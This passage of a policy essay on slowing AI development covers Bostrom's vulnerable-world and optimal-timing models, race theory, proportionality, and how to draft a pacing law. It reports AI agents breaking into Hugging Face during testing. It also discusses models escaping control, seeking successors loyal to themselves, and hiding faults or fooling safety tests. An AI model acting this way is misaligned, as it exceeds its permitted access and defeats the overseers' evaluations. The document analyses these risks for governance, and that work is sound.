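The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the hardest case for the sceptic in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary kitchen materials. Nuclear bombs turned out to be difficult to make, but nobody could have known that before scientists studied the question.

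Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited power to police individuals, the world has limited power to make states cooperate, and motives vary so widely that a few people would use any weapon. Leaving it would take extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that anyone should build such a system now.

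If it is true, the danger doesn't pass. Suppose that each year brings a chance p of drawing a black ball. The chance of surviving n years is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If p is 1%, it has the same chance of lasting a century. A rule that lapsed after five years would barely change these odds. So if a power may last as long as the danger that justifies it, it seems that the power may be permanent when the danger is.

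The same formula applies to the institution. A permanent authority over technology might fall into a tyrant's hands or make a disastrous mistake that nobody could correct. If the chance of that is also 0.1% a year, the authority has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand years. Defenders would have to show that the institution is safer than the urn, and nobody has experience of either. Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt, yet they rate its risk of locking in bad values or an authoritarian regime as "Mid", the same rating they give to light regulation.

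A permanent danger also doesn't require permanent control by the same institutions. Towns will always have fires, so every generation needs a fire brigade, but each council can reorganise the brigade or replace its chief. In 2100, the duty to prevent catastrophe will fall on the institutions that exist then, which can keep an old rule if they still think it necessary.

Defenders can reasonably reply that a town survives a year with a bad fire brigade, but a single lapse could be fatal in a vulnerable world. They may therefore not want voters to be able to abolish the protection on a whim. This supports making abolition slow, for example by requiring two votes some years apart, but not making it impossible, because the officials of an authority that nobody could overrule would come from among the same foolish voters.

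It is also unclear whether a vulnerable world calls for control over the pace of research. Slower research would delay a catastrophic technology without ruling it out, so the delay would help only if people used it to develop protection. Bostrom doubts that people could halt technological progress in general. He thinks developing protective technologies before dangerous ones is more promising, which requires officials to distinguish between kinds of research rather than set one rate for all of it.

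Finally, no experiment could refute the hypothesis. If a century passes without a black ball, the next ball may still be black, so a power that rests on the hypothesis alone could never expire. Governments therefore have a strong reason to want evidence about a particular technology before they claim power over it. They have some evidence about AI, but it covers only systems that people have built or expect soon.

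### The duty to prevent harm in the three test cases

The duty supports the waiting-period law better than either of the others. The law applies mainly to companies whose own work creates the risk, in a country whose government has a duty to control them. A wait of 60 to 90 days is also about as long as OpenAI took to understand what it had seen in May, so it could give evaluators time to find a fault before a model helped to build its successor. Officials would still have to show that audits and better isolation were not enough, and shorten the wait if evaluators learned to do the work in a week.

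The duty to cooperate gives governments a reason to negotiate the compute treaty in good faith, but they may decline to sign it. States that stay out would still have their own duty to control dangerous laboratories, but that duty would not require them to adopt the treaty's cap. The treaty is hardest to defend where it restricts people who endanger nobody, such as university teams and researchers whose ideas might one day help someone else. Members could justify these restrictions as Wellman justifies taking the car, but only while no narrower restriction would work, and the justification weakens over decades. Members also need to say what evidence of safety would satisfy them.

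The vulnerable world hypothesis is the strongest argument for a permanent pacing authority, but it doesn't justify one. If the world is vulnerable, people may always need someone with the power to stop dangerous technologies. But they would also need to be able to replace whoever held that power, and the authority's unamendable power would prevent this.

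## Weigh what a slower pace saves against what it costs

A government may be right to fear advanced AI and still choose a remedy that does more harm than good. Courts in many countries guard against this with a *proportionality* test. To uphold a restriction, judges must find that it helps to achieve its aim (*suitability*), that no milder one would achieve the aim as well (*necessity*), and that its benefits outweigh its burden (*balance*). In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a law that treated anyone with illegal drugs as a dealer unless he proved otherwise. The judges agreed that stopping dealers was an important aim, but they struck the law down as unsuitable because having a small amount of a drug is poor evidence of dealing.

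A legislature can apply the same test to a pacing rule before passing it. Almost every number it would need is an assumption, but working through them shows which ones matter.

### Suitability and the effect of rivals

Slower progress is worth something only if people use the time to make AI safer. Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts from this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that humanity loses if developers need more time for safety research than a race allows, and that anyone who admits this could happen but rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die in that case.

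How much a month of delay improves safety depends on when it comes. Lifland and colleagues would save most of the delay for late in development, when AI systems do much of the research, because haste is most dangerous then and capable AIs can help with safety work. A constant cap on the share of compute for capabilities research does poorly by this standard, since most of the extra time comes while models are still weak. A rule that lets only older models help with AI research does better.

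A rule is also unsuitable if it only moves the danger abroad. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that if the United States halted AI development, China would need about a year to catch up. They put China's lag in raw capability at only four to eight months, but thought catching up would take longer because much of its progress came from copying American models and methods.

An agreement between the two countries would provide more time, but not unlimited time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks a large coalition could hold the frontier for at least a few years, but doubts it could for decades. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons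 programme for years after joining the treaty that banned it, and a team working on algorithms would be easier to hide.

Rivals may have their own reasons to wait. In Carlsmith's illustration, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that rushes while its rival waits raises its own risk from 10% to 50%, which may be more risk than winning is worth. But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway.

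Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much a state must fear catastrophe before waiting serves its own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C on the same scale. A state does best to pause, given that its rival pauses, if

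C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × q − 1

where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, s is the chance that racing ends safely, and q is the chance that the rival wins if both make the same choice. B measures how much a state gains by racing against a paused rival. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology.

With two equal states, a winner who gets everything, and a σ of 0.1, a government that trusts its rival to pause should pause too if C is above about 1.6, meaning it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. A companion formula puts the threshold for pausing against a rival that races at about 8.9. Between those values, both states could settle into pausing or into racing, depending on trust. If one state would win four times in five, its threshold for joining a pause falls almost to zero while the weaker state's rises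 to about 3.1, which makes the weaker state harder to persuade.

In the model, a pause removes all the risk and neither state can cheat in secret, so a moratorium looks easier than it is. Its prospects also depend on how severe leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more worried, but their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and summits from 2023 to 2025. President Trump's refusal to slow down is evidence against this.

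### Necessity and milder remedies

If auditors catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to people, slowing every company might help, but Lifland and colleagues point out that it would be better to withdraw that model until its developer has a remedy. They favor a limit on each company's risk for this reason. A company could stay under the limit by using a safer design or better monitoring, and could keep advancing if it had strong evidence of safety.

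Another milder option, proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-author of the moratorium paper, is to avoid systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build narrower tools instead. If such tools could find most of the medicines people want from superintelligence, a limit on all frontier AI would be broader than necessary. Carlsmith, who discusses the proposal, expects people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

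Governments can also prepare to slow AI without yet doing so. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", which is close to what the July signatories requested. Inspectors, chip records and a tested procedure cost little compared with a halt, so it takes much less evidence to justify them. A legislature that wants to go further should be able to say which danger would remain if companies were well audited and isolated their models properly.

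### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The strongest case for speed comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher better known for warning about AI. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and ageing. Bostrom limits his analysis to people alive now and asks when a launch would give them the longest lives.

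In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than they would get without a launch if

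(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

So launching lengthens the average life as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also compares launching today with never launching, but few supporters of pacing want to wait for ever.

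Bostrom therefore adds time. He assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances, so that after t years it is p = p₀e⁻ʳᵗ. Each further year of waiting removes r × p of the risk. But a fraction m₀ of people die during that year and miss the launch, which would have gone well for them with probability 1 − p. It follows from his equations that waiting is worthwhile as long as

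r × p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

where m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch. This small term credits people with the ordinary year they live while waiting. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Bostrom sets the annual risk of death before superintelligence at 1/40, or 2.5%. If the risk of catastrophe from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of eight months. A starting risk of 50% raises the delay to 9.4 years. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20% and 3.9 years for 50%. If safety doesn't improve, launching at once is best in the model even at a risk of 95%, since waiting gains nothing.

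The 2.5% is a weak point. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the world's people. Bostrom's figure is higher because he spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive will die in old age. Carlsmith uses 0.75% and thinks Bostrom's figure is much too high, though he says he hasn't fully traced the difference. For a delay of a few years, 0.75% is the better figure, because it counts the people who would die during the delay. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% lengthens Bostrom's best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

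The best launch date depends on people's values as much as on death rates. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

### How much risk a year of delay must remove

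The same formula shows how much risk a year's delay must remove to be worthwhile. The table lists these amounts in percentage points, and all its inputs are assumptions. Its right-hand column follows Carlsmith in considering humanity's whole future. He assumes that some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying that future, and that superintelligence would end such dangers.

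| Risk of catastrophe if launched now | People now alive, 2.5% die each year | People now alive, 0.75% die each year | Humanity's future, 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

If the starting risk is 20%, a delay that lowers it by one percentage point a year is justified using Carlsmith's death rate but not Bostrom's. A delay that lowers it by 0.3 points a year is justified only for someone who gives great weight to future generations, and a delay that doesn't lower it is never justified. Carlsmith thinks it would be quite easy to lower the risk by between 0.1 and 1 point a year, at least for the first few years, so he favours a delay of several years.

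Even the right-hand column doesn't support waiting for certainty. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, further delay stops being worthwhile once the risk is down to about 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Officials who demanded a formal proof of safety might therefore wait too long, as Carlsmith also warns.

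Lifland and colleagues give illustrative numbers for the most dangerous period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task. They suppose that this period lasts a year and a half at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. They also suppose that, with outside assessors and a ceiling on risk, the United States could cut that chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. Spread over three companies, the 40% risk is roughly 1% a month for each.

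Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% after 17 months. If the regime stretched the dangerous period to three years and still allowed each company 1% a month, the total risk could reach 66%. Slowing down under this monthly limit reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the period grows, so regulators would need to limit the total as well.

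A cut from 75% to 40% is a reduction of 35 percentage points for perhaps a year of delay. Better monitoring and safer designs might account for most of it, but if the slower pace contributed only a tenth, those 3.5 points would still exceed every figure in the table. Anyone who believes numbers like these should accept a short delay, but they are examples, and nobody has measured the real ones. Lifland and colleagues call their ceiling "enormously high", since American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

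### Building quickly and pausing at the end

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause before they deploy it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can study only weaker systems until superintelligence exists. During the pause, they can study it directly and use its help, so he expects safety to improve quickly at first and then more slowly.

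In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to reach that point. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%. If the length of the first stage can also vary, the best plan is often to skip those five years and reach the productive pause sooner.

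Basing the length of a delay on test results works better than fixing any end date in advance. Bostrom models officials who don't know how risky a system is but learn from regular tests. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though it shortens the average wait in one from 6.3 years to 4.2 and lengthens it in another from 1.3 years to 3.2. A rule that ends when a system passes good tests is therefore milder than a fixed delay and may also be safer, provided that developers can't train the system to fool the tests.

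The advice assumes that a finished system is fairly safe until its developer deploys it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before release, and a more capable system might do worse. Thieves could also copy the model during the pause. A company that has built an extremely valuable system also has a strong incentive to cut the pause short, so a government that wants a pause at that point needs a rule in place beforehand. Pausing too early is risky too, because people who decide that the pause was pointless may refuse a later one that matters.

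### Who may take the gamble

Bostrom notes that the 97% probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of people who would die. His simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, yet almost everyone would call the plan mass murder. For anyone who cares whether humanity continues, the 97% gamble is even worse than the plan, because it would probably leave no survivors.

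A defender can answer that killing people chosen by lot is worse than allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected numbers match. But a developer who launches a system at a known risk of 97% is not merely allowing it. Bostrom's better defence is that the model shows only what lengthens life expectancy, and he says that his analysis alone supports no particular policy.

Critics also object that Bostrom leaves out future people. Carlsmith calls ignoring them "a morally glaring omission" when their existence is at stake. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader adds that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think a perspective limited to present people is the right one all things considered, but that it may be part of one that is. He adds that governments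 give little weight to people who might live millennia from now. It would also be an error to count trillions of possible people as much as actual ones, because the eight billion now alive would then hardly matter. A legislature that can't settle how much future people count can still prefer rules that are acceptable whether or not they are included.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Before anyone builds superintelligence, he would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, because that would amount to a ban.

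The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient consents to the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would put everyone at risk without asking them. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice regardless of who ought to make it. That is true, but it follows that adding up everyone's interests doesn't give anyone the right to impose the gamble.

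It also doesn't give anyone the right to impose the delay. A woman with a fatal disease might accept a 20% risk for the chance of a cure, and she may lose that chance with each year of waiting. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. Officials who set the pace will mostly be healthy and comfortable, so they could easily underestimate this loss.

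### The dangers of the pacing body

A domestic regulator can control the pace of AI development without controlling AI, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Carlsmith thinks this separation would be hard to maintain internationally. To approve the next American model, an international body would have to study its secret methods, and the US government would assume that Chinese staff were passing them to Beijing. The two countries could get around this problem by sharing all their secrets or building AI in a single joint project, or one could become strong enough to impose its rules on the other. But a single project or dominant country would hold enormous power.

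Opponents of strict limits on compute call them draconian. Monitoring AI chips would threaten privacy more than monitoring uranium does, though supporters of the limits often compare the two. Inspectors already track uranium, which has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and they can monitor a power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity. AI chips have thousands of legitimate uses, and nobody has found a way to identify only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. Whoever ran a system for monitoring chips while democracies were weakening might use it to impose a permanent tyranny, which could be worse than extinction.

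This argument is strong against rules that cover small computing clusters and research everywhere. Carlsmith agrees that the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on algorithms would be much scarier than controls on compute. The argument is much weaker against a law that covers a handful of companies. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, since the company or government that won the race might dominate everyone else.

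The table can include this danger. Suppose that the pacing body creates a 0.5% chance each year of permanent tyranny, and that this is as bad as extinction. At a starting risk of 20%, a year's delay must then reduce the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, rather than 0.08, to be worthwhile for humanity's future. The 0.5% is invented, but supporters of a powerful body should have to defend their own estimate of the chance of tyranny.

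Officials could also abuse a limit on pace for petty reasons. Under a ceiling of 1% a month, an assessor could stop a company the government disliked by rating it at 1.2% instead of 0.9%. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February show that such quarrels happen. Lifland and colleagues think a compute rule would also make bribery easier to catch. Bostrom expects an exemption for national security to push AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it.

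A halt may also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Officials might postpone a launch each time its date arrived. This could happen even if each official's preferences stayed consistent, because younger officials would replace those who grew old, so the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Competition would normally end the delays, but a single international body with wide discretion would have no competitor. Bostrom finds it less dangerous for a leading company to use its own lead to work on safety, since that pause ends when a rival catches up, though such leads currently last only months.

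### Proportionality in the three test cases

The waiting-period law needs to reduce risk only slightly to justify the delay. If a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock's simulation suggests, and the starting risk is 20%, the whole delay must reduce that risk by about 0.2 percentage points, or 0.7 points at Bostrom's death rate. The law gives evaluators time with each new model. Bostrom thinks time is most useful at that stage, as do Lifland and colleagues. The delay is also probably too short for rivals to overtake, and the law creates no worldwide surveillance. But it would fail the test of necessity if evaluators finished in ten days and companies still had to wait 60.

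The compute treaty could delay development by years instead of months, but only if the United States and China both joined. Each additional year of delay would remove less risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes two percentage points, the eleventh about 0.7 and the twenty-first only 0.24. By then, another year of delay would no longer benefit people now alive, even at the lower death rate. It might still be worthwhile for humanity's future, but not if the enforcing body carried a 0.5% yearly risk of tyranny. On these assumptions, a ten-year treaty is much easier to justify than one lasting several decades. Its drafters would also have to explain why they need a cap below the compute of models that people already use safely.

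The permanent pacing authority is unnecessary, because a body that later governments could reform or abolish could slow AI just as much. Its harms would also eventually outweigh its benefits, since each further year of delay removes less risk, approaching none, while the danger of abuse remains. If researchers showed in 2060 that superintelligence was safe, the authority could still block it, and patients it might have cured would keep dying.

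## Write the limits of the power into the rule

A pacing law that is right when it passes can be wrong three years later. Evaluators may learn to test a model in a week, or better algorithms may bring harmless models under the law. Drafters can't foresee which of these will happen, but they can decide in advance what evidence would end the law, who must produce that evidence, and what happens if nobody acts.

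### Whether to act before the danger is clear

These decisions matter most when a government acts early, because it then knows least. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to build the capacity to regulate AI without yet using it. Governments would spend almost any amount of public money to collect reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, pay for independent testing and hire experts, but would not restrict development. Stricter rules could be *if-then commitments*, which take effect only if a stated event occurs. Winter and Bullock distrust earlier regulation because officials predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete.

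If-then commitments work only if people recognise the triggering event in time, and Barnett doubts that they will. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He wants them to locate existing AI chips now, require new ones to report their location, limit small buyers' direct purchases, and keep chip-making concentrated in a few places. He notes that none of these measures halts AI development.

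Both proposals include reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. They differ in the burdens they place on people who endanger nobody. Barnett's plan could leave a start-up renting chips because it could no longer buy them, while Winter and Bullock's would not. Barnett is probably right that some thresholds are invisible. But an invisible threshold might always lie just ahead, so a government can't use his argument alone to decide when it has done enough.

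Both proposals also assume that a government can hold a power without using it, or give it up later. The American national emergency over Iran is a warning against relying on that. President Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and froze Iranian government assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but eight presidents from both parties have renewed the emergency every year, 46 times by November 2025. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025) gives as reasons that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the United States is still implementing the agreements of January 1981. The Federal Register's 2024 notice gives the same reasons in the same words. Trump (2026) extended a second Iran emergency, which dates from 1995, for another year.

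Congress tried to limit emergencies declared by presidents with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a notice. Congress can also end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and they could not override him.

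Some temporary powers do end. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency after three years. The renewals of the Iran emergency don't prove bad faith either, because the United States has had serious quarrels with Iran since 1981. But few American voters notice that emergency, whereas almost everyone noticed Covid. A pacing law would probably get more attention than the Iran emergency and less than Covid. AI companies would lobby to end it, but patients whose medicine came late might never know that the law had delayed it.

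A drafter can respond by setting different time limits for different powers. Duties to report and powers to inspect could last ten years, so that a government can still see danger coming. The power to make companies wait could last a year or two. Winter and Bullock, similarly cautious, left an expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how officials can abuse such powers.

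### The danger and the trigger

If a law states the danger it is meant to prevent, later legislators can check whether that danger still exists. "The risks of advanced AI" is too vague, because some risk will always fit the phrase. It would be better to name the danger that models help to build their successors before evaluators have found the models' faults. A vague statement lets officials replace one reason with another, as they did over Iran, where the reason changed from a hostage crisis to administering the settlement of that crisis. It is a sign of failure when officials' reasons for renewing the law no longer match the reasons for passing it, or when officials copy their reasons from year to year.

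With a measurable trigger, companies know in advance when the law applies, and officials find it harder to single one out. But a numerical threshold can go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it would still have put the model far below the bill's threshold.

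Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model", because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They accept that this gives more power to unelected officials. As a compromise, the legislature could choose what the trigger measures and set a range, and the agency could choose a threshold within it. If models below the threshold do as well on dangerous tasks as models above it, the trigger is a bad one.

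A rule written in words can be as easy to evade as one written in numbers. Anthropic's voluntary wait, which Häggström quotes, applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and starts after training. A company bound by a law with that wording could dispute whether a model counts as an advance, or choose a convenient date to declare training finished.

### The term, the vote and the burden of proof

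If a law has a fixed term, its opponents don't need to win a vote to end it. The term should be short relative to how quickly AI changes. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports a bipartisan proposal to stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. At the rate IFP estimated, the length of task that AI can complete grows about 35-fold in three years. If the term is too short, though, companies may prepare their largest training runs for the week after it ends. Inspectors would see these preparations in orders for chips and electricity.

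If renewal requires a fresh vote, the power ends unless legislators act, which reverses the rule for American emergencies. This safeguard fails if party leaders put the renewal into a bill that members feel they must pass. In December 2023 Congress extended a disputed surveillance power, Section 702, for four months as part of the annual defence bill. A law can require a separate recorded vote, but a later legislature can set that requirement aside, so voters should be suspicious when a renewal has no debate of its own. Deadlock can cause the opposite failure, in which a law lapses while most legislators still want it.

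The rule must also say who bears the burden of proof. If companies have to prove that AI is safe, the restriction may never end, because nobody can rule out every danger. If the agency has to prove that the danger continues, it may fail because the companies hold the evidence. A fair clause would put the burden on the agency, but require companies to hand over their test records and let the agency assume the worst about any they withhold. If a renewal report contains no evidence from the past year, the clause isn't working.

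### Loosening and leaving

Amodei said Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times. A statute that sets a wait should also set conditions for shortening it. Otherwise the wait will lengthen with each alarming result and stay that long even when later results are reassuring. Even officials with the power to loosen a rule have a reason not to, since the public will blame them for an accident but probably not for a delay. Legislators should ask for an explanation if an agency has changed a wait six times and lengthened it every time.

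An exit clause matters most in agreements, because a party that can leave is more likely to join. But Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a laboratory facing a halt to years of work might withdraw, restructure or move that work abroad. They want any contract to specify what happens in that case, and would have investors, insurers and cloud providers deal only with supervised laboratories. They would also delay the binding parts until a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign doesn't have to slow down alone. An exit clause is failing if members threaten to leave whenever a decision goes against them, or buy chips before giving notice.

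### Two designs for stopping a model

Review by a court or another outside body protects companies from officials who are mistaken or vindictive. It fails if the reviewers can't judge technical evidence, or if they decide too late to matter. Two proposals from October 2026 show how much this protection depends on the question reviewers must decide.

That month, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade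 a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

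Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Cimino compared it to urgent cases in workplace and chemical safety, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February make the worry about abuse reasonable.

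Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that even the workplace law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports him. If the government had gone to court in June 2026, before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, a judge would have seen only odd network logs, which are weak evidence of an imminent billion-dollar loss. Even in August the damage was still small, so the department would have had to argue from what such agents might do next.

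An example with invented numbers shows how much the standard of proof matters. Suppose wrongly stopping a model for ten days costs $200 million and wrongly releasing it costs $50 billion. Stopping it is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.4%. A court that required disaster to be more likely than not would allow the release of every model with a risk between 0.4% and 50%. But the calculation assumes that officials are honest and stop the model only once. Officials who could renew the stop every ten days could ruin a company without ever proving that its model was dangerous.

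Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin inside the company, which would record the name of a person who made each important decision and could answer for it. An independently funded supervisor, whom the company couldn't dismiss, could stop any action on a short published list, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

Each laboratory would also publish two lengths of time for every new generation of model. The first runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is how long an independent team needs to complete a review whose contents the team fixed beforehand. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months, but its only review team needs six months for each. After two years, the laboratory has built six models and the team has checked three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished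 work *review debt*.

Under a completion rule, a laboratory would state in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step. This largely avoids the problem of proof of danger coming too late. Anthropic's draft requires the government to show that a model is dangerous, while a completion rule requires the supervisor to show only that the checks are unfinished. Proponents of the rule don't claim that checking must be faster than building, and a long review can still miss a fault.

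A laboratory can game the design by starting the building clock late or choosing checks so easy that they never delay anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this, and want the supervisor to keep the raw logs and publish every change to the counting rules. They also consider a power to stop unproven until someone has used or tested it. They think lasting oversight will need a statute, because publishing the clocks does not slow anyone down and a contract binds only the laboratories that sign it.

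Such a statute could combine the two designs. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast appeal. If officials could stop a model for ten days and then needed a court's approval, they could act on early evidence but could not keep the model offline on suspicion alone. If the statute also required new evidence for another stop, they could not simply renew the first one every ten days.

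Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved some way towards the critics. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposed in a November essay that government be able to block training runs as well as releases, through a defined administrative process. A qualified agency could also block models that reached capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Parekh reads this as close to a licence to train, since the government would not have to prove an imminent risk.

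### A worked example

The following waiting-period law is an illustration. Its dates and most of its numbers are invented, but the 60-day starting wait comes from the range Amodei proposed.

| Clause | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| **Danger** | Models may help to build their successors before evaluators find the models' serious faults, such as evading restrictions or hiding actions |
| **Companies covered** | Those that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months |
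| **Trigger** | A model completes tasks at least 25% longer than the company's last cleared model could |
| **Restriction** | The company may not use the model for AI research for 60 days, after which the model counts as cleared |
| **Term** | 1 July 2027 to 31 December 2028 |
| **Renewal** | A separate recorded vote in each house, for at most 12 months |
| **Burden of proof** | By 1 October, the agency must show that evaluators found serious faults in at least one in five models reviewed that year, some of them after day 14 |
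| **Review** | A company may appeal to a court, which must rule within 14 days while the wait continues |
| **Adjustment** | Every six months, the agency resets the wait to the longest time evaluators needed to find a serious fault, within limits of 14 and 90 days |
| **Exit** | A company leaves when its spending falls below the threshold, and a model is exempt if evaluators find it useless for AI research |

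The trigger compares each model with the last *cleared* one, so small steps accumulate. Ten improvements of 3% each compound to 34%, which is over the limit.

Evaluators might also find fewer faults because models have become better at hiding them. The agency therefore plants known faults in some test models without telling the evaluators which ones. If the evaluators miss more than one in ten of these, finding few real faults doesn't count against renewal.

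*Safety evidence has improved.* By October 2028 the evaluators have reviewed ten new models in a year. They found 19 of 20 planted faults. Only one model had a serious fault of its own, and they found it on day 9. The agency has already cut the wait to 14 days. It can't meet its burden of proof, so it recommends no renewal, no vote takes place, and the law ends on 31 December. A separate statute with a longer term still requires companies to report and admit evaluators.

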